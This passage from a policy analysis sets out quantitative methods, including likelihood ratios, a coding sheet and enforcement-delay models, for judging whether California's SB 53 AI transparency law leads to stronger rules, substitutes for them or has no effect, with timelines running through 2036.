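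Coders who agree on what each finding favours may still disagree about how strongly it does so. López and colleagues give the twelve observations in their example to two imaginary readers. One assigns a likelihood ratio of 5 to each ordinary observation and 50 to a revealing memo, while the other assigns 1.5 and 2. Their combined ratios are 156,250 and about 15.

### Reporting a range

One set of figures can't represent such disagreements, so coders should show the results under other reasonable figures. The table does this for the four-way example, changing one figure at a time.

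| Change | Stepping stone | Substitute | Ratchet | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 16% | 21% | 36% |
| Loosening under the ratchet: 0.2 to 0.4 | 22% | 13% | 35% | 29% |
| No disclosure cited under the stepping stone: 0.3 to 0.5 | 38% | 14% | 18% | 30% |
| Audits under the substitute: 0.15 to 0.4 | 21% | 34% | 17% | 28% |

The first two changes account for how new the New York and California laws were, and the third accounts for Illinois having no earlier law of its own. All three are defensible, but each of the four explanations has the highest percentage in one row. A fair report would give ranges without naming a winner: 21–38% for the stepping stone, 13–34% for the substitute, 17–35% for the ratchet and 28–36% for no effect.

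More findings would help if they were independent. The formula that López and colleagues use for their ratio of 20.67 gives 2^(n+1) − 1 when all n findings favour the same explanation. Three findings give a ratio of 15, below their threshold of 20, while four give 31. Their method compares only two explanations at a time, so an observer would have to repeat it for each rival.

### A yearly scoring sheet

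Two people should fill in the sheet separately for one government and one kind of law. Before the year starts, they list the possible outcomes for each sign, including "nothing happened", and give a low and a high estimate of each outcome's probability under each of the four explanations. At the end of the year, they copy in their estimates for the outcomes that occurred. If a finding adds no information beyond an earlier line, they enter 1 in all four columns.

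| Before the year starts | Entry |
|---|---|
| Government, kind of law and year | |
| Stronger rule in question | |
| Sources to search | |
| Starting odds for the four explanations | |
| Date on which the coders fixed these entries | |

| Sign | What to record | Finding and the event behind it | Stepping stone | Substitute | Ratchet | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Facts legislators learned only through mandatory disclosure | | | | | |
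| Follow-on bills | Stronger bills that passed or failed, and the source of each reason | | | | | |
| Enforcement | Highest step officials reached, and under which law | | | | | |
| Agency powers | Powers and duties that officials gained or lost | | | | | |
| Useless duties | Duties that evidence showed to be useless, and whether legislators cut them | | | | | |
| Fatigue | Share of last session's sponsors who returned, compared with similar states without a law | | | | | |
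| "Enough" | Former supporters of stronger rules who said existing law was sufficient | | | | | |
| Preemption | Stronger rules that a higher level of government blocked | | | | | |
| Developer conduct | Safety commitments that companies kept, strengthened or dropped | | | | | |
| Product | Starting probability × all the figures in the column | | | | | |
| Share | Product ÷ sum of the four products | | | | | |

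| After the year ends | Entry |
|---|---|
| Lowest and highest share for each explanation | |
| Agreement between the coders, with kappa | |
| Entries on which they still disagree | |
| Result without any signs they added during the year | |
| Smallest change to one figure that would produce a different leader | |

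## How early a verdict can be reached

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so by early December the record covered about eleven months. That is long enough to expose some faults in the law's design, but too short for most of the events that would distinguish between the explanations.

### How little early silence proves

Suppose a willing enforcer brings a public case under SB 53 once every two and a half years on average, and that a case is equally likely to come at any time. The probability that *t* years pass without one is:

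P(no case) = e^(−t ÷ 2.5)

Here e is approximately 2.718. If the enforcer never acts, silence is certain, so the likelihood ratio in favour of "never enforced" is 1 divided by the probability above.

| Time without a case | Probability if the enforcer is willing | Likelihood ratio for "never enforced" |
|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 69% | 1.4 |
| 3 years | 30% | 3.3 |
| 5 years | 14% | 7.4 |
| 10 years | 2% | 55 |

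The ratio reaches 10 after almost six years, in the autumn of 2031. Even then, someone who initially thought a willing enforcer was four times as likely as an idle one would put the odds of "never enforced" at only 2.5:1 in favour. A single lawsuit would refute that claim immediately.

The wait depends heavily on how often a willing enforcer is assumed to act. If it acted once a year on average, 2.3 years without a case would favor the conclusion that the enforcer is idle by ten to one. If it acted once in five years, this would take 11.5 years. The model also assumes that a case is as likely in the first month as in any other, although investigators need time to build one. If no case could come in the first year, every wait would be a year longer. The model further assumes that companies commit provable violations. If they don't, the absence of cases can't distinguish a willing enforcer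 from an idle one.

### How long first penalties took under other laws

Dated cases are a better guide than an assumed rate. Three laws that regulate technology companies give these waits:

| Law | Duties began | First notable penalty | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | May 2018 | French regulators fined Google 50 million euros in January 2019 | 8 months |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | January 2020 | The retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million in August 2022 | 32 months |
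| EU Digital Services Act | August 2023, for the largest platforms | The European Commission fined X 120 million euros in December 2025 | 27 months |

The average is about 22 months. When the model uses that figure, eleven months of silence has a probability of 61%, and it takes 4.3 years of silence to reach a ratio of ten to one.

That is probably too quick for SB 53. People remember these three laws partly because regulators enforced them, so the list leaves out laws that nobody enforced. SB 53 also covers very few companies, whereas the data protection regulation applied to organisations of every size across Europe. Campaigners complained about Google within days of that regulation taking effect.

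The Digital Services Act is the closest match, because the Commission began with only 19 very large platforms and search engines. It opened its case against X in December 2023 and imposed a fine almost two years later. If California's attorney general opened a case under SB 53 in early 2027 and took as long, the penalty would come around the start of 2029.

The California privacy law is also useful because the same office enforced it. Until 2023, the law gave companies 30 days to correct a violation after the attorney general notified them. The office could therefore change companies' behavior without filing a public case, and outsiders who counted only penalties would have missed the change.

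### How long laws last before legislators change them

Stronger statutes can take far longer to arrive than penalties. The US food and drug law of 1906 dealt mainly with adulterated and falsely labelled products, and Congress did not require companies to show that new drugs were safe until 1938, or effective until 1962. Congress passed its main law on toxic chemicals in 1976 and did not overhaul it until 2016. An observer might well have called the 1906 law a substitute in 1916 but could have called it a stepping stone by 1940.

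Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that major federal laws are less durable when written by diverse coalitions than by strong, unified ones. A later project report from the same line of research, listed in the grants database Grantome, adds that Congress amends laws sooner if they passed under divided government.

A federal AI law passed in 2027 would come from a Democratic Congress and a Republican president. These findings suggest that Congress would revise it relatively soon, which would ease the fear of a weak federal rule staying in place for decades. But revision may still be slow. Merrill (2018), in *Interpreting an Unamendable Text*, argues that political polarisation has made important framework statutes, such as the main antitrust act, even harder to amend.

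The political scientist Eric Patashnik studied six reforms that served the general public but had no powerful interest groups behind them. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) reports his conclusion that such reforms last best if they change institutions or the way officials make policy. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that the political battle continues after a law passes. On this view, the New York and Illinois laws have better protection than California's SB 53, because New York has a fee-funded office and Illinois is creating an auditing business, while California mostly added duties to existing offices.

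The best figures on how long policy changes actually last come from state referendums. Freitas-Groff's *How long do policy changes matter* summarises a study of more than 800 state policies put to close referendums since 1900. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, against just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Many of the policies that narrowly failed were passed within a few years or decades.

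On these figures, most policies stay in force, so an AI rule's survival for ten years is little evidence of a ratchet. A stronger rule that fails once may also return, so one defeat is weak evidence of substitution. In September 2026, for example, two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom ordered agencies to develop safety plans that revived parts of the bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

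Freitas-Groff also looked for slippery slopes and backlash, and found only slight signs of either. This is weak evidence against the ratchet, though he checked only for later versions of the same policy. He found that policies persisted less when they were likely to attract more interest after the vote, or when they left more room to negotiate, as taxes do. Rules for frontier AI have both features, so they will probably change more often than a typical ballot measure.

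### Whether AI's pace shortens the delays

The events of 2026 give reason to expect a faster answer. Illinois added audits just over nine months after Newsom signed SB 53. In November, less than eleven months after the law took effect, the Governor of California proposed baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, and authority to order an emergency shutdown. Under the proposals, the state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. A comparable change in drug regulation took 32 years.

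Newsom also wants to shorten the administrative delay. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reported on 1 December that Newsom planned an executive order letting agencies prepare to implement AI laws that the Legislature had not yet passed.

More incidents could also speed up enforcement by giving officials more to investigate. If they doubled the assumed rate to one case every 15 months, 2.9 years without a case would be enough to reach ten to one.

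However, states can pass laws faster than they learn from them. Audits were an old idea when Illinois adopted them, and the incidents that alarmed California became public through other means than SB 53. SB 53's own evidence comes from one set of state reports a year, however quickly the models improve. Courts can take years to decide a case and any appeals, agencies usually wait for a budget before they hire, and Illinois legislators delayed the audits by a year, to 2028, amid this alarm.

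Rapid change can even make a verdict harder to reach. If California replaced developers' own frameworks with state standards at the start of 2028, there would be only two years in which to observe whether the original duties were enforced. Two years with no observed enforcement would give a likelihood ratio of 2.2, and waiting longer could not raise it.

The fast pace of AI development will probably shorten the wait for new rules much more than the wait for evidence about why legislators passed them.

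### What the November 2026 elections changed

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), WilmerHale counted 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats for them, with a few races still open, and expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

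It is less clear that voters asked for rules on catastrophic risk. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim thought AI had decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Both can be right, because an issue can matter to people without changing whom they vote for. The poll also combined AI with data centres, and the campaign concerns WilmerHale lists are jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

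Democrats may therefore spend their effort elsewhere. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (*Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, 2026) expect the party to divide, because it won with many different kinds of candidate and needs results that voters notice in daily life before 2028. President Trump can also veto a bill. Overriding him takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so by WilmerHale's count Democrats would need at least 34 more votes in the House and 12 in the Senate.

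If Congress or California passes a stronger law in 2027, the elections will make it harder to credit SB 53, because the new majority or the new governor could obviously be the cause instead. The elections would also make a strong bill's failure more informative, because in such favourable conditions lack of support would be a less plausible explanation and substitution a more plausible one. This applies mostly to California, since a presidential veto could explain a failure in Washington.

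Xavier Becerra, California's governor-elect, has become more favourable to regulation. In September, he and his Republican opponent both declined to commit to Newsom's safety guidelines, according to LAist's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). By November, Wolffe reports, he was calling Newsom's recommendations "a starting point that I will build on" and promising independent verification, full incident reporting and shutdown authority. He changed his tone before California's first annual reports under SB 53, so those reports can't have persuaded him.

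The new Congress may also make it harder to see what transparency laws contribute. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) predicts subpoenas early in the year, once committees have organised. If a committee forces a company to hand over its incident records, legislators will learn through a subpoena facts that SB 53 was meant to reveal. Coders should put such facts in a separate category.

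### Which explanation can be settled first

The claim that SB 53 substitutes for stronger rules in California is probably the first that evidence can reject. If the Legislature passes mandatory standards in 2027 and Becerra signs them, SB 53 will not have prevented them, whatever the reasons they passed. A federal law that overrode state rules could confirm the legal form of substitution just as quickly, once a court or an agency applied it to a stricter state law. Substitution through loss of interest in stronger rules takes longer to confirm, because a bill that fails in 2027 may pass in 2028.

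The stepping-stone prediction could gain strong support early but would take years to reject. It would gain that support if even one fact from the January 2027 reports visibly changed a bill by the autumn. If none did, defenders could reasonably reply that the first reports contained too little information, and it would take several more rounds of reports before that reply became unreasonable.

For the no-effect explanation, the order is reversed, and evidence against it can arrive sooner than evidence for it. A clear trail from a report to a law would count heavily against it, while support has to build up through comparisons between states with and without a transparency law. New York and Illinois have passed laws so similar to California's that the comparison will have to rely on other states, and even some of those are adopting parts of California's model. According to WSGR Data Advisor,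 a law firm's blog, Connecticut copied California's whistleblower protections, with some duties starting in October 2026.

The ratchet hypothesis will take longest to judge, because it can be tested only when the evidence supports loosening a rule, for example after audits show that a particular report never contains anything useful.

Suppose, for illustration, that such an occasion has a 20% chance of arising in any year. The chance of at least one is 67% in five years (1 − 0.8^5) and 89% in ten. Legislators would need a session or two to respond, and a single refusal could have other causes, such as a crowded agenda. Two or three refusals would be much more convincing, but at this rate three occasions would take 15 years on average. Small technical duties may offer earlier tests, since officials can find a form useless even when AI looks dangerous.

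### A calendar of informative dates

| Date | What happens | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2026 | California's new Legislature is sworn in | How the new bills read before the first state reports |
| 1 January 2027 | California's first reports on incidents and employees' disclosures, and its first advice on the law's definitions, fall due | Whether developers report anything, and whether officials ever propose loosening |
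| 1 January 2027 | New York's law and most of Illinois's duties take effect | Whether New York's office uses its power to add duties, and whether companies report different incidents there |
| 3 and 4 January 2027 | The new Congress convenes, and Becerra becomes governor the next day | Whether the new leaders treat existing law as a base or as sufficient |
| Autumn 2027 | Becerra signs or vetoes the year's bills | Whether a stronger rule can pass in California, and what reasons he gives |
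| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's framework and audit duties begin, and New York's first annual report falls due | Whether outsiders find that companies keep their commitments |

Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had already drafted bills from his administration's recommendations, according to Wolffe. Wolffe did not learn their names but pointed to proposals from Senators Josh Becker and Jerry McNerney. The reports came out in January, so they cannot have influenced those drafts. An observer who saves the first version of each bill can later check what legislators added after reading the reports. Newsom would like a special session so that the laws take effect immediately, which would leave even less time for the reports to influence them.

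It is easy to read too much into the January 2027 reports, because a short one could reflect California's narrow definition of an incident more than companies' conduct. The reports would be most useful if they revealed something previously unknown, even a minor fact. New York's law will help once it takes effect, because the state's office can require more detail by rule. If a developer reports an incident there and the office then requires a fuller account, California's legislators will have a working example of what their own law lacks.

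Illinois's audits may not produce informative findings until late 2028 or early 2029. The duty to have a framework begins on the same day as the duty to have it audited, so an auditor who started in January 2028 would have almost no compliance to examine.

### Fair judgements at one, three, five and ten years

After **one year**, in January 2027, an observer can fairly judge whether the law operates at all by checking whether companies publish frameworks and the state produces its reports. They can also see where the drafting fails, for example if the definition of an incident misses obvious cases. One year is too short to show which way the law is pushing later legislation. A year of silence from the enforcer has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

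After **three years**, in January 2029, there should be three sets of California reports, two from New York and perhaps a first round of Illinois audits. California will also have completed a two-year legislative session under a new governor. If no bill in any state has used a mandated disclosure by then, there would be strong reason to doubt that legislators learn mainly from disclosures, although the law might still have built up expertise. Three years is also long enough for a provisional verdict on substitution for particular bills, such as a testing requirement that failed twice for the same stated reason.

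By **five years**, in January 2031, the country will have had another presidential election and California another election for governor. Observers will be able to see whether interest in AI safety survived a change of leaders and, if there has been one, a quieter year. It would be fair to judge whether a single state's law acted as a stepping stone, acted as a substitute or had no effect. Silence on enforcement would by then be moderately strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 7.

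At **ten years**, in January 2036, silence would be close to conclusive under the assumed rate. The ratchet could also be tested fairly if the evidence had supported loosening at least once or twice. If it never had, the ratchet would remain untested. By then, legislators may have replaced so much of SB 53 that the verdict would mainly help people writing laws about some other technology.

All these dates hold only if nothing decisive happens sooner. A leaked memo or a federal override, for example, could settle one of the questions within a week.

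### The cost of judging early and the cost of waiting

A hasty verdict can mislead advocates in either direction. If they decide in 2027 that SB 53 is a substitute, they may oppose modest laws in other states that would have produced useful evidence. If they decide it is a stepping stone, they may accept a similar federal law because they expect Congress to improve it, even though California acted in response to an election and a series of hacks.

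Waiting also has risks. Freitas-Groff attributes the persistence of policies mainly to fading attention, so a rule that legislators could pass in 2027 may have no sponsor by 2031. The danger from AI may also grow in the meantime. The Carnegie report on SB 53, whose lead writer was Scott Singer, says that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented concerns, and predicts that incidents will become more frequent and more serious.

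Legislators can often act without a verdict on SB 53, because they mainly need to know whether current rules cover the danger. Suppose a legislator sees a 30% chance that the rules don't cover it, and that two more years of reports would settle the question. In invented units, waiting those two years does 10 units of harm if the rules don't cover the danger, so the expected harm from waiting is 0.3 × 10 = 3. A new rule would remove the danger, but if it is unnecessary, it does 2 units of harm each year it stays in force.

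If the unnecessary rule stayed for ten years, its expected cost would be 0.7 × 20 = 14, and the legislator should wait. If it expired after two years unless the Legislature renewed it, the expected cost would be 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, and acting now would be slightly better. An expiry date therefore lowers the expected cost of acting on incomplete evidence, as long as legislators let unnecessary rules lapse.

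The same reasoning favours caution about a permanent federal override. If Congress passed one in 2027 that covered audits, it could cancel Illinois's audit requirement before the first auditor reported. Federal audits might be better, but the states would no longer be trying different rules, and it would be much harder to learn what their transparency laws would have led to.
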